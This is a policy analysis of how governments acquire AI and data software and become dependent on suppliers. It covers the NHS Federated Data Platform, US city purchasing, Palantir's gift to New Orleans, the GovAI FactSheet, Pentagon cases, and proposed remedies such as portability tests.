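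A team from Imperial College London began an independent evaluation only in 2026. Find Tender's *Federated Data Platform (FDP)* lists its dates as March 2026 to February 2029 and its cost as about £584,000 before tax. If NHS England had commissioned the evaluation when the FDP started in 2024, ministers might have had at least interim findings before they decided whether to extend the contract.

### What the NHS would keep if it left

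The NHS owns its data, the tools it has built or commissioned, and the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things such as dates, patients and beds. All of this runs on Foundry, which Palantir owns. NHS England says it can export its data at any time and that the contract has terms for moving to another supplier. It has also trained its own engineers and lets other companies offer applications on the platform.

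These protections are stronger than anything the Pentagon has made public about Maven, but switching suppliers would still take work. Hennessy compared the FDP to a bank vault where customers build things partly with the bank's own tools. Customers who change banks know what they built but have to leave some of the tools behind. He agreed that organizations with very little before the FDP were now most at risk of lock-in. Those organizations also seem to have gained the most from the platform. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, urged MPs to get a warranty from Palantir that the data model contains none of the company's intellectual property.

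### The 2027 decision

NHS England committed to three years of the FDP contract, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. The first term ends in early 2027. Politicians and campaigners often call this a break clause, but a break clause normally lets one side end a contract before its term is over. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want to continue.

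Whether the decision is to end a contract early or to extend it affects who has to justify it. Ending a contract early sounds drastic, whereas extending one commits new public money, which ministers should be able to defend. In practice, with 139 trusts using the platform, letting the contract expire would have been more disruptive than extending it.

In June 2026, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the government use the contract's break clause and find a British or in-house replacement. The next month, the Health and Social Care Committee urged ministers to start preparing an alternative, citing public mistrust and a lack of evidence for the claimed benefits (Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*).

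On November 16 health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's NHS contract, which he called "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new competition will begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. It will favor open standards and allow foreign companies to bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could. The government's review had reportedly found that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical.

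That finding is believable but does not settle the matter. Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, points out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Ministers could therefore have let the contract expire and kept the service running while they looked for a replacement. Hospitals would have used Foundry until about 2029 either way, but they would have had less reason to build new work on it if the contract had been expiring. However, the government had not yet begun a competition, so a hurried exit could have left the NHS without a replacement when the support ran out.

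The new timetable is tight too. A competition that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months will end around the start of 2029. The winner will then have at most about three months to move every trust before the extension expires in March. If the competition starts in the autumn, it will finish after the extension expires. Even if everything goes to plan, the NHS will probably have to use the 24 months of support or one of the remaining one-year extensions. Doctors' Association UK, which called the extension a missed opportunity, belongs to a coalition that wants the NHS to write an exit plan now rather than after it chooses a new supplier.

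More hospitals may come to depend on the platform. In *NHS*, a written answer from April, health minister Ahmed (2026) described planning guidance under which the government expects every trust to join the FDP and start using its core products by the 2028/29 financial year. The NHS is due to choose the platform's next supplier that same year, which could be Palantir again if ministers let it bid. Imperial's final report is not due until 2029, so the NHS will have to write the requirements for the new contract before it has the full evidence on whether the current one worked.

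## City governments: AI acquired outside formal bidding

NHS England used a government catalogue with standard terms even for its £1 order with Palantir. Employees in many US cities can start using an AI product less formally, because local purchasing rules often apply only above a minimum price.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They recruited cities through personal contacts and ended up mostly with large ones, so the study is better evidence of how AI gets past review than of how often this happens.

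### How AI gets past review

In a full competition, a city publishes its needs, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. At each step, someone can ask how well the AI works. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities usually acquire AI in other ways, although they did not count purchases.

| Route | What the city can skip |
|---|---|
| Free or cheap online service, sometimes bought with a government purchasing card | Bidding and contract talks; the city accepts the vendor's standard terms |
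| Donation from a company, foundation or university | The same steps, since the price is below the threshold |
| "Piggyback" contract, in which a city adopts another government's deal | Its own competition, and often any new terms for AI |
| AI feature added to software the city already has | A new purchase, which would normally prompt a review |

Cities set price thresholds so that staff can concentrate on the riskiest purchases. Price can be a poor guide to the risk of AI, though it is a fair one for office chairs. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, and its maker could have used the recordings to improve its models.

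An IT director in that city said it was hard even to learn about small purchases before colleagues made them. The federal exemption for pilot programs is stricter because a chief AI officer must at least certify and track each pilot.

Cities can review AI tools even when they cost little or nothing. One city sends every arrangement with a company through a central office and requires a contract even for donations. Three of the seven cities had created a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones.

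New AI features in existing software are harder to control. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out of them, and employees in several cities struggled to turn off AI in software they needed, a problem similar to that of GSA's unrequested chatbot. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but it could not have given up its main office software so easily.

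Formal bidding did not guarantee good testing either. Cities usually checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems, but typically did not check whether an AI product's answers were right. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents false information. Cities also could not use paywalled products until they signed a contract. A free trial could therefore produce better evidence than a formal competition, if someone used it to test the product.

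### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement that gave the city free use of Gotham, Palantir's data-analysis software. James Carville, a political consultant who has been a paid adviser to Palantir, said the project was his idea. Type Investigations (2018), reporting with the technology site The Verge, found that the agreement never went through public procurement and that key city council members did not know about it.

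Landrieu's office said the council did not have to approve the agreement because no money changed hands, according to Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*. The council might not have voted on a paid deal either, because New Orleans has a "strong mayor" system in which the council does not approve police contracts. But a paid deal would probably have appeared in a budget, where council members could have noticed it.

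The program was not strictly secret. In *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2018) recalls hearing a presentation about it at a conference, but council members do not usually follow such conferences.

Gotham combined police reports, emergency calls, ballistics data, jail bookings and other records. An analyst could enter someone's nickname, supplied by a witness, and see whom that person was connected to. Analysts also drew up a list of about 3,900 people, or 1 percent of the population, whom they considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The city used the analysis to help choose people for meetings where officials offered job training and other help, and warned of harsh prosecution for anyone who committed another crime.

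Palantir told Stanley that the project never involved machine learning, statistical models or AI. If so, the New Orleans case provides little evidence about AI, but it shows how a police department can acquire sensitive software as a gift.

Palantir's own evidence on accuracy was mixed. Its *NOLA Murder Reduction* states that analysts could identify 35 to 50 percent of likely shooting victims from the list of 3,900. But a table in the same document shows that a narrower group of 2,916 people included 38 (26 percent) of the 146 people shot dead in 2014. Members of this group were about 45 times as likely to be killed as other residents, yet almost 99 percent of them were not killed that year. Palantir did not say whether analysts had drawn up the list before those deaths, and it is much easier to identify victims afterward.

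Two University of Cincinnati researchers evaluated New Orleans's wider violence-reduction program. Homicides fell across the city when the program began, but the researchers found no statistically significant drop at that time in the neighborhoods it targeted. They did not know that the police were using Palantir, or that a gang database they had helped design was feeding into its software, so they could not separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the program.

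Palantir also used the gift to look for paying customers. Its staff cited New Orleans in a sales pitch to the Chicago police. The asking price was about $3 million, and Chicago did not buy.

### Why New Orleans could leave

The city's agreement with Palantir expired on February 21, 2018, after three extensions. The Verge published its investigation six days later. In mid-March, Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement because the police no longer used the technology in daily operations, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). The publicity probably made a renewal less likely, but the police had largely stopped using the software before the story appeared.

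The department could easily stop using Gotham because few people depended on it. Two analysts were its main users between 2013 and 2016. The second left in January 2018, and the department had not hired a replacement when the agreement lapsed. Many more officers had training and licenses for COPLINK, an IBM program with some of the same functions, and the department had learned to reproduce some of Gotham's other functions without Palantir. Gotham worked from copies of records that the city kept in its own systems, so the city did not have to recover the originals from Palantir.

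In 2018 officials had a reason to play down their use of Gotham. An earlier presentation, co-written by the first analyst, had called it an "integral part of the investigative process", according to The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract, Cantrell administration works on new* (2018). The vacant analyst job is better evidence of how much the department used Gotham than either description, because the department had left the job unfilled before the program became a scandal.

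Six years of free use therefore did not lock the city in, though it might have if hundreds of officers had filed their daily reports through Gotham, as Marines now do through Maven.

The agreement raised legal questions that remained after it ended. Defense lawyers in gang cases said prosecutors had never told them about Palantir. Kentrell Hickerson challenged his conviction, arguing that prosecutors should have disclosed any relevant material from the software. The district attorney's office replied that Palantir had played no role in his case. A review in 2012 could have settled what the police had to record and disclose.

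By October 2018, a task force created by the new mayor, LaToya Cantrell, was working with the first Palantir analyst to plan another tool to identify people at high risk. This time the aim was to offer them social services instead of involving the police. Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist who was to build the tool, suggested public meetings so that the city would not "repeat Palantir", but others involved thought these would take too long.

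Stanley argued for laws that require elected officials to approve police surveillance technology before anyone acquires or uses it, regardless of price. Such laws would close the gap for donations, but someone still has to notice when the police start using a new tool. In 2022 the New Orleans council passed an ordinance regulating facial recognition. French (2025) reported that a nonprofit called Project NOLA later scanned faces on its own street cameras for two years and sent possible matches to police officers, despite a city policy against such surveillance. The nonprofit had no formal contract with the city, and officers downloaded its app, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). By December 2025 the police could use the cameras again, but the live alerts were still off (Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police*).

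### The GovAI FactSheet

Even a city that reviews every AI product needs information from the vendor, and a small city may not know what to ask. San José, California, had trouble getting answers about privacy and data use, and its staff learned that other governments had the same problem. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies attended the GovAI Coalition's first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition published its first templates the following March. Andrews (2026) reports in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that the coalition had members from more than 900 agencies by April 2026.

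The Coalition's best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about a product, including its purpose, training data and performance. The Coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and 3 meant substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed ten public officials and nine people who worked for vendors.

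Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and where they might not work, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 22 on evaluation and testing. Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no numbers.

The other 18 FactSheets contained some results, but often not enough detail to interpret them. One vendor claimed 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". If the product were a chatbot, a city would need to know the test questions, because a chatbot that handles questions about trash collection well might do much worse on eligibility for housing aid. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so officials could not repeat the tests or compare products on the same test.

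These scores measure disclosure, not quality, and a vendor may have tested its product carefully without publishing the results. Several vendors worried that competitors could get their answers through public records laws. Others had built their products on another company's model and could not see its training data. Vendors also used the form to advertise, perhaps because the registry can be where a customer first sees their product.

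Officials could use the FactSheets to rule out products meant for a different job and to prepare questions for the vendor. For example, if a vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, as one did, an official could ask who does the reviewing and how often they reject the system's output. But the forms rarely let officials judge whether a product was accurate enough to buy. Better answers from vendors would not fully solve this, because some officials also struggle to interpret them. In the earlier interviews, a privacy specialist said her department did not know how to tell whether a reported performance figure was good.

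### A useful form or a weak standard?

The Coalition's main argument is that agencies have more bargaining power together. A vendor can ignore a town of 20,000 people more easily than hundreds of agencies that use the same form. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* reports that members struggled to get vendors to complete FactSheets when they asked alone, and had more success together. With a shared registry, agencies do not each have to request the same information. If the maker of a free tool has submitted a form, an employee could also check the registry before signing up for a tool that no purchasing office will review.

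The FactSheet is also only part of the Coalition's plan, which includes standard contract terms. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by someone who works for San José, called these two documents critical to reforming AI purchasing. The contract terms go further than the FactSheet by requiring vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them and give the government a way to monitor performance. Cities that "piggyback" on another government's contract or accept a vendor's online terms often lack these protections.

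But vendors can meet the shared standard without showing that their products work. In practice, a vendor must submit a FactSheet to join the Coalition, which mainly checks whether the form is complete, not whether it is accurate or technically sound. A busy official could mistake a completed form for a sign of approval. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the Coalition's leaders, advised them not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone, but to combine the forms with independent audits, trials and shared reports from agencies that have used the products.

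The form probably helps small buyers, because many would otherwise have no list of questions, and they can use even a vague answer to decide what to ask next. The form would be a stronger standard if the Coalition rejected submissions that left out test results or did not describe the test data. Some vendors might then stop submitting forms, but cities would learn which vendors were unwilling to answer.

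A city still needs someone with the authority to reject a product. In one of the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied, the council had made AI reviews compulsory. When a vendor there called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", the official in charge refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though vendors had not met the city's standards.

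## Comparing the cases: dependence, testing and the cost of leaving

The table covers nine cases in which a government office adopted a particular product. It leaves out mainframes because that evidence covers thousands of purchases, and Ada and GOSIP because they were standards.

| Case | Route of entry | Competition | First known compulsory test or approval | Committed by then | Did the buyer leave? |
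|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GCC High | One department's security approval | Not reported | Justice Department approval, early 2020; FedRAMP approval, December 2024 | Several agencies and defense contractors by the FedRAMP approval | No |
| REAN Cloud | Prototype OTA | 2017, for a small prototype | Check of the prototype, November 2017 | $9.0 million | Apparently, after GAO's 2018 ruling |
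| Army headset (IVAS) | Prototype OTA | No new one for production | Operational test, May–June 2022 | About 5,000 headsets, $370 million | Yes, in 2025 |
| Army network (NGC2) | Two prototype OTAs | Between two teams until June 2026 | Security review, September 2025 | Agreement worth about $100 million | No |
| Maven Smart System | Experiment, then software licenses | Unclear for the platform | Security authorization, date not public | Unknown | No |
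| Claude at the Pentagon | Partners' software | Rivals under contract from July 2025, after use began | Vetting before Top Secret work | No Top Secret use | Yes, in 2026, under orders |
| Claude at HHS | $1 offer through GSA | Planned, after a sole-source award | Security authorization | $1 | In part: the FDA began moving to Gemini after the president's February 2026 order, but HHS planned a new Claude award that October |
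| NHS data platform | £1 catalogue order | 2023, after almost three years of use | Privacy assessment, apparently after hiring | £1 | No; extended to 2029 |
| Palantir in New Orleans | Gift | None | None known | Six years of free use | Yes, in 2018 |

Auditors, courts and journalists examined most of these purchases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how common dependence is. They can still provide evidence against an explanation.

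### The legal route

The legal route alone does not explain dependence, because products that entered without competition were not always the hardest to remove. Palantir's software entered New Orleans, the NHS and the Pentagon informally, but New Orleans dropped it while the other two expanded it, so something that happened after entry must explain the difference. The Army's uncompeted production deal with REAN lasted only four months before GAO recommended ending it. When the NHS held a full competition, it chose the supplier it already had.

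GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) allows a rough comparison between two Pentagon acquisition routes. GAO asked 20 weapon programs whether they used replaceable parts with open interfaces, which make it easier to change suppliers. Nine of the 11 middle-tier programs said they did, compared with five of the nine major programs, even though the major programs faced stricter rules.

Two of these programs were adapting the same Navy missile. The Navy ran its version as a major program and decided against open interfaces because of cost and schedule. The Air Force used the middle tier, and its managers first proposed repackaging the existing design, but the service's acquisition leaders refused and required open interfaces. In this pair, senior officials' priorities mattered more than the acquisition route. However, the sample is small, and the programs described their own designs.

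The procurement route clearly mattered in other cases. FEMA could not require more testing because it had used an existing contract, and both US and British rules let a buyer cite the difficulty of switching suppliers as a reason to skip competition. But dependence can also affect the choice of route, since an office that already depends on a supplier may choose the route that lets it stay.

### Growth in daily use

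The extent of daily use fits more of the cases in the table. New Orleans had two main Palantir users while it relied on the system and none by the end, whereas Maven had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper. Several civilian agencies removed Claude within days or weeks, but the Pentagon needed more than seven months.

*不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting, reports that the Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several of the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, about a month after the deadline, including for operations against Iran. This seems to conflict with Under Secretary Emil Michael's statement in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier, unless those operations used Claude in some other system.

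The same case is evidence that daily use doesn't fully explain lock-in, because the Pentagon did leave. Heavy use made the exit slow and, according to a former defense official, painful. The Army stayed with Microsoft's headset for more than two years after a failed test, although hardly any soldiers used it. Greenstein's mainframe results also fit this explanation poorly, because whether an office had any of a supplier's systems mattered much more than how much it had invested in them.

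High use can also result from a decision to commit, in which case user numbers partly measure what managers have ordered. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Under NHS guidance, every trust is expected to join the data platform.

### The product's merit

Some products spread because people like them. The Army corps that first adopted Maven had little invested in it and could have chosen something else. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its suicide-prevention tool because it was not much better than what the department already had.

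But the Army ordered thousands of headsets before finding out that they made soldiers ill, and FedRAMP approved GCC High even though its reviewers lacked confidence in it. Claude also counts against this explanation, because Hegseth excluded it days after praising it.

Merit is also the hardest of these explanations to check. The Army published no scores for the two NGC2 designs, and the NHS published none for the losing bids. Michael says Maven users prefer the newer models to Claude, but he has released no test. Users' satisfaction may also partly reflect their familiarity with a system rather than its merit.

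### Locked in to a supplier or to a standard

An office that leaves a supplier may still be tied to a standard, as the Pentagon was with Ada. But leaving a supplier can also end a standard, as it did with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon changed models.

Dependence on a supplier can weaken a standard the government sets itself, as it did when FedRAMP approved GCC High. When one company's product becomes the standard, as with Anduril's data layer for NGC2, the standard can create dependence. If the Army later wants to replace Anduril, it may have to change the standard as well.

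### An invented AI purchase on the software pathway

The cases show what buyers did, but not whether the official instructions would have helped them do better. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines this by taking two imaginary programs through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

One program was an AI system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was ordinary software that planned fuel-efficient flights. Because both followed the same route, any difference in how well the official guidance fit them would come from the product. For each of five areas, the researchers identified the documents a program office must produce and checked whether the guidance specified their contents. They rated the guidance "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

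| Area | Rating for the targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required content on the origin of training data, the quality of labels and dataset versions |
| Testing and model assurance | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in separate documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to the data, model and settings behind it |
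| Monitoring and updates | Partial | Rules for detecting declining performance and deciding when to retrain |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review to confirm that operators can override the system |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner in all five areas. Some guidance existed for the targeting AI, but a program office would have to find it in supplementary documents and decide for itself how to apply it. Testing got the best rating only because the Pentagon's AI office had published separate guidance on models whose results vary. An office that missed this guidance might test the AI like ordinary software.

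The data gap could make a program dependent on its supplier. The program might buy the right to use a model's training data but never ask for records of how the supplier labeled it. Lugo and Davis warn that retraining might then become infeasible in practice. If only the original supplier understood the labels, it could be the only company able to update the model.

The monitoring rating may be too generous. It relies partly on the M-25-22 purchasing memo, which excludes national security systems, and a targeting program would normally be one.

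One author, who had worked in defense acquisition, assigned all the ratings, and another expert might have rated some items differently. The study also covers only written guidance, not what programs do in practice. It is least informative about chatbots that the Pentagon licenses for general office work, because these need much less custom planning. To close the gaps, the study proposes an AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on data and predefined triggers for retraining. That would save program offices some searching but give them more to write.

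### Keeping several suppliers in use

The Pentagon has begun to do this on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added two more companies' models at the end of August. Having a second NGC2 team also gave the Army an alternative when the first team's prototype had security problems.

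The drawback is duplicated work, including slow security reviews. Kahn, who studies reliance on machines, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon can take "months and months and months".

Suppose a spare model costs $2 million a year to keep ready, and a switch costs $6 million with the spare but $20 million without it. The spare saves $14 million if the office has to switch, so it pays for itself if the chance of switching in a given year is above one in seven. The spare may be worth keeping at a lower chance if the incumbent cuts its price in response.

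Splitting the work among suppliers leaves less for each, and some may decide that a small share does not justify the cost of getting approved. Several suppliers may also depend on the same cloud provider, so an office with three chatbots could still lose all of them at once. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing and recommends that agencies use more than one cloud provider.

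### Open interfaces required by law

Congress required major defense programs entering development after January 1, 2019 to use modular designs with open interfaces "to the maximum extent practicable", and later extended the requirement to other programs. The aim is to let the Pentagon replace one part, such as a sensor, without going back to the company that built the rest.

Fourteen of the 20 programs GAO reviewed reported using this approach, but none had formally compared its costs and benefits. Pentagon officials said there was no agreed method for doing so. They gave examples of savings on a patrol aircraft and submarine combat systems, but the other savings are mostly forecasts.

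The drawbacks of open interfaces come early and are easier to see than the benefits. The Air Force planned open interfaces for the B-52 bomber's new radar, then dropped them partly because they would have cost $40 million to $60 million. Officials also worried about delay, although test failures and other problems made the program ten months late anyway. Open interfaces can also help an adversary look for weaknesses.

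Adding open interfaces later is harder. The Navy took part of its hypersonic missile from an earlier prototype that lacked them, and officials decided they had no time to redesign it. AI prototypes could have the same problem if developers connect dozens of applications before anyone specifies the interfaces.

A requirement does not necessarily drive suppliers away. After the Air Force required one interface standard for new air-launched weapons, companies began including it in bids to the Navy without being asked. But a company that profits from being hard to replace has a reason to charge more or not bid.

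Open interfaces also can't fix a bad product. The Army reported that IVAS had a modular design, but soldiers still got headaches from using it. Open interfaces don't end dependence on a platform such as Maven either. Eyre suggests requiring platform owners to treat other companies' products the same as their own, which would reduce dependence on particular components but leave the platform's owner in place.

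### Pricing data rights at the first award

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. At that point, it can ask every bidder to price the rights it might need later, such as the right to share labeled data or an interface's technical details with a rival supplier.

Suppose one company bids $10 million and would charge another $1 million for these rights, while a second bids $9.5 million and would charge $4 million for them. With the rights included, the first company's total is $11 million and the second's is $13.5 million, so the company with the lower bid costs more. If the buyer waits until after the award to ask what the rights cost, it has no competing offer to compare with the winner's price.

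The two missile programs handled the rights needed for open interfaces differently, and the results are not yet known. The Navy did not obtain the rights, and GAO expects slower upgrades and fewer possible suppliers. The Air Force arranged for them and accepted a longer, more expensive development in the hope of cheaper changes later. The computer-vision part of Maven offers some evidence from AI, where staff had to settle data rights before they could write contracts that kept later competition open.

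An office may pay for rights it never uses, and negotiating them takes time and legal expertise. Suppliers are more likely to refuse this remedy than the others, because it covers things they sell elsewhere. The evidence for this is mostly industry warnings, such as the objections to GSA's AI clause, rather than counts of companies that declined to bid. But Anthropic did give up its Pentagon business over contract terms, so refusal is a real risk. An office can lower that risk by asking for its own prompts, records and test results, but not the model itself.

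### Portability tests before renewal

M-25-22 tells agencies to seek terms that make data and models portable, but a contract term does not show that a move to another vendor would work. An agency could test this by exporting a sample of real work, loading it into a rival's product and having the same staff do the same tasks with both products. It would record the hours spent on repairs, the functions lost and any change in accuracy.

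None of the buyers in the table is known to have done this before a renewal. The Pentagon tested alternatives after deciding to leave. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June, more than three months after the president's order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. An earlier trial might not have shortened the security reviews, but officials would have known how much time to allow.

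The test has to end well before the renewal date to be useful. The British government reportedly found that it could not replace Palantir in four months, and by then it had little choice but to extend the contract. A test a year or two earlier could have left time to hold a competition.

The rival may also refuse to spend months on a trial if it expects the incumbent to win, so the agency might have to pay it to take part. Charges for moving data out of a cloud service add to the cost, and Eyre recommends that contracts prohibit them.

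The agency should probably keep the results to itself. By Cabral and Greenstein's bidding argument, an incumbent that knew them might raise its price.

### Tests triggered by the number of users

Whether a product must be tested now often depends on the kind of program or on whether an agency calls it a pilot. A rule could instead require an independent test when a product reaches, say, 1,000 regular users, however the agency acquired it. This would cover free trials, software licenses and orders on existing contracts.

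No government in these cases has tried such a rule, but Maven's growth suggests where to set the number. Its user count has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a six-month test that began at 1,000 users would end with about 1,800. If it began at 50,000, it would end with about 90,000, and removing the product would be much harder.

Pausing new accounts during the test would limit the number of users, but it would delay access to the tool just as demand was rising, perhaps during a war. Letting existing users continue would reduce the disruption. The testers would also need enough staff, and the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost most of its employees.

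A small company might decline to sell to an agency if it had to pay for a test that cost more than the contract was worth, so the government would probably have to cover the cost. Offices could also stay at 999 accounts or share logins.

Even an honest count of users can miss the most sensitive systems, because a few users can judge many people. The two analysts in New Orleans, for example, drew up a list of about 3,900 people. A sensible trigger would therefore also count the people being judged, or be based on what the system does, as it already is in the civilian rules for high-impact AI.
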